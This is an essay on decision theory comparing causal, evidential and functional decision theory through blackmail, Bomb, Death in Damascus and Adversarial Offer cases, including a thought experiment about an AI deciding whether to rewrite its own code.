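It seems obvious that the AI should take the opportunity, because the researcher could then tell from the original code that the AI would rewrite itself and refuse, and would not release the virus. But an AI that follows CDT treats the researcher's copy as something it can't affect. If the copied code leads to a rewrite, the AI is safe whatever it does now. If it doesn't, the researcher will release the virus, and the AI will want to be able to pay. So it leaves itself as it is. If it were certain that the researcher would release the virus, being able to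 pay would save it $50 million, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would spend $49 million to prevent the rewrite.

An AI that followed CDT might rewrite itself on its first day to deal better with predictors, but only for predictions that the rewrite could still affect. Anyone who already had the original code could exploit the AI for as long as it ran. Making the AI choose a policy instead of an act isn't enough either. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of CDT that asks which policy would have been best before the AI saw the virus. This version refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail but pays in Retro Blackmail, because it still treats the copy as independent of the AI.

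EDT agents can commit themselves later than CDT agents, but a blackmailer can still exploit them. She has to finish her research before a CDT agent hears of her, whereas with an EDT agent she only has to make sure that he first hears of the scheme from her letter. Most real blackmail probably begins with a demand that the victim did not expect, and once it arrives, neither kind of agent wants the contract.

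### Is keeping a commitment a rational choice?

Even if you commit yourself in time, refusing the blackmailer may not be a rational choice. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz regards it as uncontroversial that you should commit yourself before the prediction if you can. But he thinks this turns your future self into an automaton, who takes one box by carrying out a plan rather than by making a decision. If he is right, someone who refuses the blackmailer under a contract hasn't shown that refusing is the rational response to her letter.

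Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if you had. They think a correct theory of rationality should endorse its own use, and they object that a CDT agent would stop using CDT for future problems if he could. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this consequence.

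You could also try to commit now to refusing every blackmailer. Schwarz doubts that such commitments are beneficial in general. In his case Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if you are someone who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, so people who have committed to taking one box do worse. The equivalent for blackmail would be a rich eccentric who paid large sums to anyone who would give in to a blackmailer.

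Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory is safe from a problem designed to punish people for what they would do in a different problem. They claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, and they admit they have no formal definition of fairness. A commenter on Schwarz's post gives a more practical answer: people often decide whether to trust you by judging your character, whereas vengeful demons are rare. This is convincing for blackmail, at least, because many criminals look for people who will pay, and hardly anyone rewards people for being easy to extort.

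### Working out when to refuse

An FDT agent doesn't need a contract. When it gets the letter, it compares the policy of paying with the policy of refusing, and it counts the effect of each policy on whether it gets a letter at all. Suppose the blackmailer is no longer perfect. She always recognises people who would pay, but there is some chance, e, that she will mistake a refuser for a payer. The expected losses are:

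Pay: 1 × $1,000 = $1,000

Refuse: e × $1,000,000

Refusing is better if e is below 0.1%. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, e is 0.09%, so refusing costs $900 on average and the FDT agent refuses. It does so even though it is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

They then say that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but by their own figures, refusing at that rate costs an average of only $110, so the agent should refuse. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100 and paying is better.

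Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the letter does affect the FDT agent's decision, because the agent is now choosing what to do if it gets a letter instead of what to do if it doesn't. But when it imagines refusing, it imagines that the blackmailer's model of it would also refuse, and that she would probably never have started the program. They add that an FDT agent would not want to switch to CDT temporarily after receiving the letter, since an agent that made such switches would be a tempting target for blackmail.

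If payers always get a letter, refusing is the better policy as long as e is smaller than the demand divided by the damage. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the AI would lose $150 million by refusing and $100 million by paying, so it should refuse unless the researcher would mistake it for a payer more than two thirds of the time. For the same damage, a larger demand means that refusing remains the better policy at higher error rates.

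You can also see how the averages come about by counting people. Imagine that the blackmailer studies 10,000 people who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse, and that her error rate is 0.09%:

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 10,000 | 9 |
| Average loss among people who get a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss among everyone | $1,000 | $900 |

The blackmailer collects $10 million from the payers and loses $9 million on her nine mistakes, for a profit of $1 million. If she made eleven mistakes, she would lose $1 million, and paying would become the better policy for her victims. When payers and refusers are equally common, refusing is the right policy if and only if the blackmailer is accurate enough to make money.

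This changes if most people pay. With nine payers for every refuser, the blackmailer could make a profit with an error rate of up to 0.9%. At 0.5%, for instance, an FDT agent would expect to lose $5,000 by refusing, so it would pay.

A CDT or EDT agent who could sign the contract before the prediction would make the same calculation. At an error rate of 0.09%, the contract would save either agent $100 on average, so each would pay at most $100 for it.

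### "You are being blackmailed"

The nine refusers who got a letter could each have saved $999,000 by paying. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers it insane to refuse. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep it secret for $1. She is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain that you will never be in a situation like this again, so a reputation for refusing wouldn't help you. Under FDT, as he understands it, you should refuse because people who refuse are less likely to get such demands. He can't see how that is relevant when, as he writes, "You are being blackmailed" and can no longer choose not to be.

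His example is more extreme than it needs to be. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent would refuse to pay $1 only if the blackmailer mistook fewer than one refuser in a million for a payer. A commenter called James made a similar point under Schwarz's post in 2022, arguing that an FDT agent will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed that it depends on how fallible she is, but correctly replied that a blackmailer could be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing to pay even $1. The disagreement doesn't depend on the sum. At $1,000 and an error rate of 0.09%, an FDT agent who is blackmailed still refuses and loses $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

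Defenders of FDT reply that refusers seldom get letters. Another commenter, artifax, argues that if the blackmailer never makes a mistake, it is logically impossible for a refuser to get a letter, and that doing badly in impossible situations is no objection to a theory. That is a good answer to critics who assume a perfect predictor, but Schwarz doesn't assume one. If the blackmailer can make mistakes, some refusers will get letters and be ruined. Artifax says that FDT still does better overall, because such cases are rarer than those in which refusers escape a demand.

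Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test of a decision theory. He would rather compare how the theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and he thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by that measure.

Refusing is much harder to defend in Mechanical Blackmail than in the case of the termite letter, because paying does save you from the program, whereas it never saved anyone from termites. The only reason to refuse is that refusers get fewer letters. The policy is better on average, but an unlucky few still get a letter and suffer a huge loss. Philosophers have used an even harsher example, the Bomb case, to question whether a policy can be right when its worst outcome is that bad. The argument for refusing also assumes that blackmailers avoid people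 they expect to refuse, but some might commit to threatening them anyway.

Schwarz suggests that changing what the victim wants can also keep blackmailers away. In his example, Stormy knows about an indiscretion of Donald's and is considering asking him for hush money. If he refuses and exposes her, they both suffer, so it is better for him to pay. But if Donald is so proud that he would rather see them both suffer than pay her, he should refuse even under CDT. Stormy can foresee this, so she leaves him alone. In Mechanical Blackmail, a CDT agent would refuse if he valued the blackmailer's ruin at more than $999,000.

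A vengeful streak has the advantage that nobody has to work out what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. People also seem to have one, and Schwarz thinks evolution may have favoured such motives for this reason. But unlike an FDT agent, a proud man doesn't adjust to the blackmailer's accuracy. If she mistook one refuser in a hundred for a payer, a man proud enough to refuse her would lose $10,000 on average, while an FDT agent would pay her the $1,000.

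## The Bomb case: must a refuser accept ruin?

An FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer even when she has mistaken it for a payer, so it loses $1,000,000 when it could have lost $1,000. The philosopher William MacAskill took this feature to an extreme in a case called Bomb, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You are the last person in the universe, and you must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The Left box is free but contains a bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take it. A predictor who died long ago set this up by simulating your choice. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and left it empty if the simulation took Left. Her predictions fail only once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right.

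EDT and CDT both recommend Right. The bomb is in Left whatever you do now, so taking Left would be evidence that you will die and would also cause your death. An FDT agent takes Left. It reasons that if its decision procedure chose Left in this situation, the simulation would have chosen Left too, so there would almost certainly be no bomb and the agent would save $100.

The arithmetic is the same as in Mechanical Blackmail, where refusing is the better policy if the error rate is lower than the demand divided by the damage. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for you as losing $1 billion:

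Right: a loss of $100

Left: $1 billion × 1 in a trillion trillion = a loss of far less than a cent

On these figures, an FDT agent would take Left as long as the predictor made fewer than one mistake in ten million predictions. The error rate in MacAskill's case is much lower. If someone had faced Bomb every second since the Big Bang, the chance that the predictor had made even one mistake would be less than one in two million.

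### Judging the act or the policy

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the best outcome if you know for certain what each act would bring. You don't need probabilities to decide between losing $100 and burning to death. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, agrees and adds that it doesn't matter how rare the situation is, because once you are in it, you know that taking Left will do you no good.

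Defenders of FDT reject the principle. Under it, Parfit's hitchhiker would also refuse to pay the driver once he was safe in the city, so she would predict this and leave him in the desert. Vaniver, a commenter under the critique, gives another example. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin that would win you $2 or lose you $1. If you win, she will pay only if she predicted that you would pay if you lost. People who would pay gain an average of 50 cents per bet. But once you have lost, you know that paying will only cost you $1, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires you to keep your money. Because the predictor foresees this, people who follow the principle never collect any winnings.

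Abram Demski, who also defends FDT there, compares complaining about the bomb to calling a bet irrational because you lost it, when the odds were a trillion trillion to one in your favour. Vaniver compares it to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. But the gambler and the passengers chose before they knew what would happen, whereas you can see the bomb before you choose. If a passenger learned that her plane would crash and could still get off for $100, she would pay.

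To make the comparison fit, imagine an airline that sabotages almost every flight taken by people who would pay $100 to get off, and almost no others. It always warns passengers when it has sabotaged their flight. People who would pay lose $100 on nearly every flight. People who would refuse can fly for years without trouble, until one of them hears the warning and stays in her seat. It is easy to see why someone would want to be the kind of passenger who refuses, but much harder to see why she should stay on the plane after the warning.

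An FDT agent almost never has to suffer for its policy in Bomb, but it nearly always does in another of Bentham's Bulldog's cases. A predictor puts everyone into a deep sleep and wakes only the people she predicts, with 99.9% accuracy, will painfully cut off one of their own legs thirty years later. Suppose that waking up is worth more to you than a leg. An FDT agent wakes up, lives for thirty years and then cuts off its leg, although this can no longer affect whether it was woken. This is like paying the driver after she has rescued you. Many people think you should pay her, but that may be because she did you a favour and wants the money, whereas nobody wants you to lose the leg.

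MacAskill suggests using CDT to assess people's characters and rules as well as their acts. It could then be right to become someone who refuses to pay blackmailers, but also right to pay once you are being blackmailed. Demski replies that the best way of making decisions ought to lead to the best acts. This looks like a disagreement about what a theory of rationality is for, and a case like Bomb can't settle it. Schwarz is firmly on the critics' side but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

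The horror of burning to death may also distort people's judgement. Another commenter under the critique imagines a button that gives you $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death. The commenter thinks most people wouldn't press it, even though driving across town to save $100 is far more dangerous. A fairer test might replace the bomb with a $1,000 fine and make the predictor less accurate. If she is wrong one time in a hundred, people who would take Left lose $10 on average, and people who would take Right lose about $100. Taking Left now seems less crazy, but if you can see the fine in the box, you still lose $900 more by taking Left than by taking Right.

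### What did the simulation see?

MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulation saw a bomb, and FDT's advice depends on it. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, it would take Left to save $100, so the predictor would put no bomb there. If you find one anyway, the predictor has made a mistake. You can take Right without affecting her prediction, because the simulation never had to choose in front of a bomb. In that case, the best policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if it isn't. An FDT agent can adopt this policy. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) points out that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of the theory in which the agent chooses a whole policy rather than a single act.

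FDT recommends taking Left and burning to death only if the predictor's simulation of you also saw the bomb and the note. The predictor then learned what you would do in front of a bomb, and put one in Left only if you would pay to avoid it. If you would take Left, she forecast your choice in a situation you will almost certainly never face, whereas in the original Newcomb's problem she forecasts a choice you will make.

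A predictor who forecasts only real choices could not leave an informative note. The simulation would have to see the same note as you, so she would have to write the note before running the simulation and learning what it would do. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem also needs a predictor who can forecast hypothetical choices. So does Parfit's hitchhiker, since the driver has to work out what you would do in the city even if she never takes you there.

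Some defenders of FDT suggest that if you see the bomb, you may be the simulation. The simulation always sees a bomb, while a real person who would take Left almost never does. If you are the simulation, taking Left does you no harm and saves the real you $100. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so you know you aren't it. And if you were the simulation and cared only about yourself, you would have no reason to save someone else $100. These are good replies, but the main argument for Left depends only on the link between your choice and the simulation's, so it applies even if you are certain you aren't the simulation.

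### Bomb as a ransomware attack

Extortionists also need to know what people would do in a situation that may never arise. Some defenders of FDT therefore compare Bomb to a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them:

| Bomb | Ransomware |
|---|---|
| The predictor works out what you would do in front of a bomb | The criminals work out what the company would do if they locked its files |
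| If you would take Right, she puts a bomb in Left | If the company would pay, they attack it |
| If you would take Left, she leaves it empty | If the company would refuse, they leave it alone |
| You see the bomb and pay $100 for Right | The company pays $100 and gets its files back |
| You see the bomb and take Left anyway | The company refuses and loses its files |

The comparison adds one thing to Bomb, a downside for the criminals if the company refuses. They will have wasted their work and may attract police attention, which gives them a reason to avoid companies that would refuse.

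On this view, Bomb belongs to game theory as much as to decision theory, because the predictor is effectively another player. Nicolas Macé makes a similar point in an online comment, saying that when the predictor is perfect, you can treat the agent as a leader who moves first and the predictor as a follower who sees that move and responds. In games, a good strategy can turn out badly in some situations. In the Ultimatum Game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Someone known to reject all insulting offers will occasionally leave with nothing, but may receive better offers as a result.

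FDT's calculation is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the rule the predictor follows and how often she makes mistakes, not on her motives. But people may think the company should refuse because refusing could discourage future attacks and keep money from criminals. Causal decision theorists can count these benefits too. Refusing has no such benefits in Bomb, because the predictor is dead and nobody else is left in the universe.

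For a fair comparison with Bomb, suppose the criminals have died, their software will still unlock the files for $100, and nobody will ever find out what the company did. Refusing to pay now looks about as foolish as taking Left. The comparison with ransomware helps explain why refusing can be a good policy, but people who would take Right in Bomb will probably think this company should pay.

The criminals' motives matter if you are deciding what sort of person to be, because criminals have a reason to avoid refusers. The predictor in Bomb has no such reason. She could just as easily have put bombs in Left for people who would take Left, and you have no obvious reason to prepare for one kind of predictor rather than the other.

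### When do two systems run the same procedure?

Bentham's Bulldog makes the more basic objection that FDT gives no definite advice because nobody has explained when two systems count as running the same decision procedure.

MacAskill illustrates the problem by comparing an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country that prints a minus sign whenever ours wouldn't and omits it whenever ours would, so its answer to 2 + 2 is −4. If people there use the sign as we do, the calculator is working out the negative of each sum, but if they use it to mark positive numbers, it is doing the same calculation as ours and writing the answer differently. MacAskill thinks that nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is correct. Whether the predictor's simulation ran your procedure would likewise depend on how you interpreted its output. With enough freedom of interpretation,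 part of the US economy might also count as running it, and an FDT agent would then have to consider how its choice of box affected the economy.

In Bomb, the first problem has a fairly simple answer. The predictor had some way of reading the simulation's output and used that output to decide where to put the bomb. If the simulation answered in French, what matters is that she put a bomb in Left when it said "droite". Nobody has found a process in the economy that matches a person's decisions in any way that person could use.

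The problem is more serious when the predictor's model is merely similar to you. Bentham's Bulldog sees no way to tell whether your brother's procedure would have a different output if yours did. Going by how often the two of you make the same choice would turn FDT into a form of EDT and bring back the problem with smoking. MacAskill adds that if you gradually made a predictor more sophisticated, FDT's advice would suddenly change at some point. Vaniver replies that this is normal, since a tiny change in price can also change which of two hotels you should book.

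FDT may not give an answer in Bomb. jessicata (2026) argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that there is no fact about what would have followed if a computation had produced a different output, so FDT cannot be properly defined. Schwarz points out that in mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so if FDT in fact recommends taking one box, you could suppose that it recommends two and deduce that the second box contains a round square. If these critics are right, FDT doesn't tell you to take Left in Bomb, but only because it makes no recommendations at all.

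A proposal called pragmatic FDT is meant to work without a definition. The agent follows CDT by default, but it looks for processes that seem to match its own decision-making, using ordinary methods such as comparing computer code or checking a predictor's record. If it finds a match it can benefit from, it instead works out the best policy, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real.

Allowing for that chance could change the agent's choice in Bomb, because if the match isn't real, the bomb will be there whatever the agent chooses. If death is again as bad as losing $1 billion, a one in a million chance that the match isn't real is enough to make Right the better choice. It is hard to imagine being surer than that about a predictor who died long ago. A commenter under the critique similarly argues that if you see the bomb, you are probably wrong about the predictor. A pragmatic FDT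 agent would therefore take Right in any realistic version of the case. It would take Left only if it could be almost completely certain about the simulation, as MacAskill's story assumes.

### A theory of commitment

Another proposal is to stop treating FDT as a theory of rational choice. Both critics and defenders of FDT would bind themselves to refuse a blackmailer if they could do so in time. You could go further and commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. FDT would then be a theory of what this commitment requires. Taking Left might be irrational, but you would do it because you had committed to it, much as you might get up early because you had told yourself to the night before.

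Critics could accept much of this. Bentham's Bulldog allows that something like FDT might describe which dispositions are good to have. It is less clear that anyone could keep such a commitment with a bomb in front of them, but someone who couldn't would probably pay the $100, as the predictor expected.

However, each theory's deadline for committing is the same as in Mechanical Blackmail. A CDT agent who learned about Bomb after the predictor had run the simulation would see no point in committing to Left, while an EDT agent would commit at any time before looking in the boxes. People who agree about blackmail can therefore still disagree about whether you should have committed to Left in Bomb.

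## Death in Damascus and the Adversarial Offer: predictors that exploit causal decision theory

A predictor can exploit an agent who follows CDT without making a threat. The predictors in this section demand nothing and don't warn of consequences for refusing. They predict the agent's choice and arrange for it to turn out badly, and the agent can foresee this and still make the predicted choice.

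### An appointment with Death

Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought the best-known case, Death in Damascus, into decision theory in 1978. In the version that Soares and Levinstein use, Death knocks on your door in Damascus and tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay or flee to Aleppo, which costs $1. If Death goes to the city you are in, he will kill you. Otherwise you survive, which is worth $1,000 to you. Yesterday Death predicted which city you would be in and planned to go there. He can't change his plans, and his predictions are never wrong.

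| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| You stay | $0 | $1,000 |
| You flee | $999 | −$1 |

An EDT agent expects to meet Death whether she stays or flees. Staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1, so she stays.

A CDT agent has more trouble. Suppose he starts out 90% sure that he will stay. He is then 90% sure that Death is coming to Damascus, and nothing he does now can change that:

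Stay: 0.1 × $1,000 = $100

Flee: 0.9 × $999 − 0.1 × $1 = $899

Fleeing to Aleppo looks far better at first. But as he becomes more inclined to go, he has to conclude that Death probably foresaw it and will be there, which makes staying in Damascus look better. Whichever city he leans towards, the other seems safer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that he reasons as though Death could predict everything about him except his final decision.

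Some causal decision theorists think he has simply stopped too early. James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, building on Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, point out that the result of his calculation is itself evidence about what he will do, and so about where Death is. He should become a little more confident that he will take the better-looking option, recalculate, and go on until nothing changes. This is often called deliberational CDT. If s is his probability of staying, he stops when the two options are equally good:

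$1,000 × (1 − s) = $1,000 × s − $1

s = 0.5005

He ends up 50.05% sure that he will stay and 49.95% sure that he will flee. Because he is more likely to stay, Damascus is more dangerous, by just enough to offset the $1 fare.

Joyce thinks that he may then choose either city, while Arntzenius thinks that CDT tells him only what to believe. Soares and Levinstein assume that he in effect tosses a mental coin with those odds. Death foresees how it will land, so the agent dies whichever city he chooses, and about half the time he has also paid $1 for the journey. The dollar hardly matters, but it is odd that he would pay it when he knew all along that fleeing wouldn't save him.

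### The random coin

In Arif Ahmed's version of the story, fleeing is free, and a stranger offers to sell you a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether you will buy the coin but not how it will land. If you use the coin to choose your city, you have a 50% chance of surviving. Otherwise, you will certainly die.

For an EDT agent, the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499 and either city without it is worth nothing. She buys it, and would have paid anything up to $500. A CDT agent starts from some probability d that Death is in Damascus:

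Stay: (1 − d) × $1,000

Flee: d × $1,000

Buy the coin: $499

The first two values always add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is $500 or more. Whatever he believes about Death, the coin is never his best option, so he doesn't pay the dollar for it, and he dies.

Schwarz, who defends CDT, replies in *Dicing with death* that the result depends on what exactly Death can foresee. Someone who is perfectly undecided still ends up somewhere, because something in his brain eventually breaks the tie. If Death can't foresee that, indecision is as good as a coin and costs nothing. With the figures above, the average results are:

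| What Death can foresee | CDT agent who stays undecided | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how the tie breaks | $500 | $499 |
| Only the coin | $500 | $0 |
| Only how the tie breaks | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

EDT does better only in the third row, which is Ahmed's case and the most natural of the four. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu complains that the story needs to explain why Death can predict so much but not a coin toss. A detailed model of your brain would explain this, because it would include whatever breaks ties in your head but not a random process outside it.

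Schwarz doesn't think CDT recommends indecision in the third row. An agent who knows that indecision will kill him should prefer any definite plan. But staying, fleeing and buying the coin each look wrong once he settles on it, so no choice is stable. Schwarz suggests that CDT may have no advice here, or may need an extra rule, which could favour the coin.

He also questions whether buying the coin is obviously right. Suppose you had to give up your arms for it. If you were confident that you would toss the coin, Death's choice of city would no longer depend on predicting yours, so you could go straight to Aleppo with a fair chance of surviving and keep your arms. I don't find this persuasive, because Death would have foreseen that change of mind too.

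Soares and Levinstein offer another case, Death on Olympus, in which it makes no difference how a CDT agent handles indecision. You can go to either city for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die on the mountain, you talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you, so you come out $500 ahead. If you survive there, you come out $1 behind. Wherever Death is, you would do better in either city than on the mountain. Every standard version of CDT therefore rules out the climb, and the CDT agent dies in a city with nothing. An EDT agent climbs and gets her $500. But this case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and anyone who takes both boxes there can again say that the predictor rewards irrational people.

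### A bargain that loses money

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) replaces Death, who has nothing to gain from his prediction, with a seller who can profit from hers. In the paper's Adversarial Offer, she sells two boxes for $1 each, and you may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and you have no way to randomize your choice that she can't foresee.

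| Her prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| You will buy box 1 | Empty | $3 |
| You will buy box 2 | $3 | Empty |
| You will buy neither | $3 | $3 |

An EDT agent reasons that any box she buys has a 25% chance of containing money. A box would cost her $1 and return 75 cents on average, so she buys nothing.

A CDT agent reasons that at least one box has money in it, whatever the seller predicted, and that he can't change which. His probabilities for money in box 1 and money in box 2 must therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. For that box:

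His expected gain: 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, or more

The seller's expected gain: $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

He buys it. If a thousand people like him do the same, the seller takes in $1,000 and pays out about $750. After paying his dollar, he agrees with her about the odds, because his purchase is evidence that she predicted it.

The EDT agent has probably walked away from two boxes with $3 in each, as the causal theorist can point out, but the seller filled them because she predicted that the agent would buy neither. Oesterheld and Conitzer stress that a CDT agent merely misses out on a million dollars in Newcomb's problem, whereas in the Adversarial Offer he chooses to give up money, on average, to another person when he could have kept it. A seller who could predict CDT agents would therefore have a reason to seek them out, while hardly anyone has a reason to set up Newcomb's problem for real.

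The seller doesn't need to predict very accurately. If she were right 51% of the time, she could put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT agent would still expect to gain at least a cent, and she would make about a cent per sale on average.

### Paying to avoid your own choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will present the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers not to present them if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to not buying a box on Tuesday.

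On Monday, a CDT agent predicts his own behaviour on Tuesday as he would predict anyone else's. He knows that he will buy a box and that the seller will probably have foreseen which one. He therefore expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday, so he pays the $0.20 on Monday. He would have lost nothing if he had turned down both offers.

Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. This one works even though the seller is wrong a quarter of the time. It doesn't depend on her knowing more than the buyer either, since someone else could make the prediction and fill the boxes without telling her the contents. The trouble comes from Tuesday's purchase, because even an EDT agent who somehow knew that they would follow CDT on Tuesday would pay on Monday. The seller would rather the buyer didn't pay on Monday, because she expects to make more from selling him a box.

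Abram Demski describes a more general method in *Dutch-Booking CDT*. You let a CDT agent place a bet as part of its act, while it is still calculating the odds causally. Then, before it learns anything else, you offer it a second bet. The agent now treats its act as evidence, so it values the same outcome differently, and you can profit from the difference.

### Could anyone predict the buyer?

The best defence of CDT would be that nobody could ever set up these deals. A truly unpredictable buyer would make money from the seller. But people are bad at being unpredictable, even when being predictable hurts them. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against human visitors. By October 2020 it had played about 2.2 million rounds and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost.

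Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives a more careful version of this defence for a related problem of Ahmed's called Newcomb insurance. You choose one box or two, and then bet on whether the predictor foresaw your choice. A CDT agent who plans both steps together finds that his plan looks worse as soon as he settles on it. Neal imagines that the agent has a button that switches between one box and two, and that a hidden timer will make his current choice final. The agent keeps pressing the button, so his final choice depends on the exact timing of the presses, which depends on details such as whether he has started thinking about dinner. Neal concludes that nobody could predict the choice without simulating the agent's thoughts in detail, which is far beyond present technology.

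If the buyer dithered in the same way, the seller might do no better than chance. But Newcomb insurance needs a predictor who is right more than 75% of the time, while the seller can make a profit at 51%, and a habit as simple as favouring the first box might give her that accuracy. The defence also fails for a deterministic computer program, because a seller who has its source code can run it and see what it does. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be unsatisfactory to say that such a program can't follow CDT.

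Neal argues that a person who is simulated in detail can't tell whether he is the original or the simulation, and that CDT then gives sensible advice in Neal's problem. This reasoning wouldn't stop the buyer in the Adversarial Offer from buying. Suppose he cares about the real buyer's money and expects his counterpart to buy nothing. If he is the real buyer, both boxes are full and buying earns him $2. If he is the simulation, his buying doesn't affect the real buyer's money, because the real buyer will buy nothing anyway. So he still has a reason to buy.

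If the buyer has a coin that the seller can't predict, he can use it to pick a box. He then has a 50% chance of the $3 and makes 50 cents on average. But ordinary CDT never gives him a reason to prefer tossing it. At best he is indifferent between the coin and the boxes, and he could break the tie some other way, such as alphabetically. If the seller always added an extra cent to box 1, the buyer might not even be indifferent. She could also watch him and empty both boxes if he took out a coin. Tossing it would then lose him money, so he would choose a box without it and the original argument would apply again.

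### Repairing CDT

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz argues that the Adversarial Offer works only against a CDT agent who acts on the beliefs he had before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which an act must still look best at the moment of choice. Buying box 1 fails this test because, once the agent is about to buy it, box 2 looks better. Buying nothing also fails, because both boxes then look full. On this version, the agent should remain undecided, and if the seller can't foresee how the tie will break, the agent makes a profit and does better than an EDT agent.

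If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box. If so, the problem goes away, but it isn't clear that CDT can explain why it is better. The obvious explanation is that people who buy a box should expect to lose money and people who don't should expect to keep it, which is how an EDT agent would reason. Schwarz could also accept that norms of rationality don't apply to such cases. He then allows that it might be right to pay the $0.20 if you think you will buy a box on Tuesday.

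His approach is close to Richard Jeffrey's requirement that acts be ratifiable. All three options in the Adversarial Offer fail this requirement, since each stops looking best once the buyer has settled on it. A defender of the requirement can add a fourth option, a fair coin toss between the boxes, which is ratifiable if the seller can't predict how the coin will land. But the seller may still be able to predict that the buyer will toss a coin. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she expects a toss, then tossing isn't ratifiable either.

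Another repair is to have the agent follow on Tuesday whatever policy he would have committed to on Monday. He then turns down both offers and avoids the certain loss. This doesn't help with the original Adversarial Offer, which has no earlier decision point. The repair also makes his choices depend on irrelevant details. Suppose that on Thursday he decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans his brain, and on Saturday he faces Newcomb's problem. If he follows the policy he would have chosen at his first decision, he takes one box, because on Thursday a commitment could still have affected the scan. Without the peppermint decision, he would take both boxes, because his first decision would come after the scan.

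I think the most promising repair changes the buyer's beliefs. He may have no good reason to settle on a single probability for each box. Suppose he considers a range of probabilities, including some on which box 1 is probably empty and some on which box 2 is, and judges each option by the probabilities least favorable to it. Both purchases then look bad, and he keeps his dollar. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so earns $1,000 more whatever the probabilities are. The drawback is that he sometimes turns down two bets when one is bound to win, and some philosophers think a rational person should always accept at least one.

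A buyer might also decline because he dislikes risk. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (2025), Solomon makes this point about similar unstable cases from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which one option is safe. Solomon argues that CDT favours the risky options only if the agent is neutral about risk, so a causal theorist can either recommend caution or dismiss the appeal of the safe option as irrational risk aversion. In the Adversarial Offer, mild caution might protect the buyer at the original prices. But a seller who was right 99% of the time could put $50 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer would then see at least an even chance of winning $50 for $1, which would tempt all but the most cautious people, while the seller would expect to pay out only 50 cents.

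### Living with the loss

Some causal theorists might reply that these cases are too strange to matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this reply to refusing to judge a car by how it performs underwater. They think few decision theorists will be satisfied with it, since Newcomb's problem is just as strange and causal theorists have long used it to argue for their view. Even if CDT was never meant for predictable agents, we would still want a theory for such agents, especially for AI systems that run on known code.

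Others might accept the loss. Causal theorists already accept that someone who would commit to one box before Newcomb's prediction should take both afterwards, because he can no longer influence the prediction. EDT agents also change their minds when they see inside a transparent box, because they learn what it contains. In the Adversarial Offer, the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer cannot influence it on either Monday or Tuesday, and he learns nothing new about the boxes between the two days. The only change is that on Tuesday he makes the choice he was forecasting on Monday.

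Schwarz is more troubled by a case from Dmitri Gallow, in which stability doesn't help. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A predictor has foreseen both choices. She put nothing in the box you will end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a $100 penalty in the one before it.

Suppose you have taken A. If you expect to keep it, you should expect A to hold nothing and B to hold $100. If you expect to swap, you should expect A to hold the penalty and B to hold nothing. Either way, B seems worth $100 more than A, so a CDT agent pays the $60 to swap. If the predictor is infallible, the CDT agent always ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while an EDT agent keeps A and breaks even.

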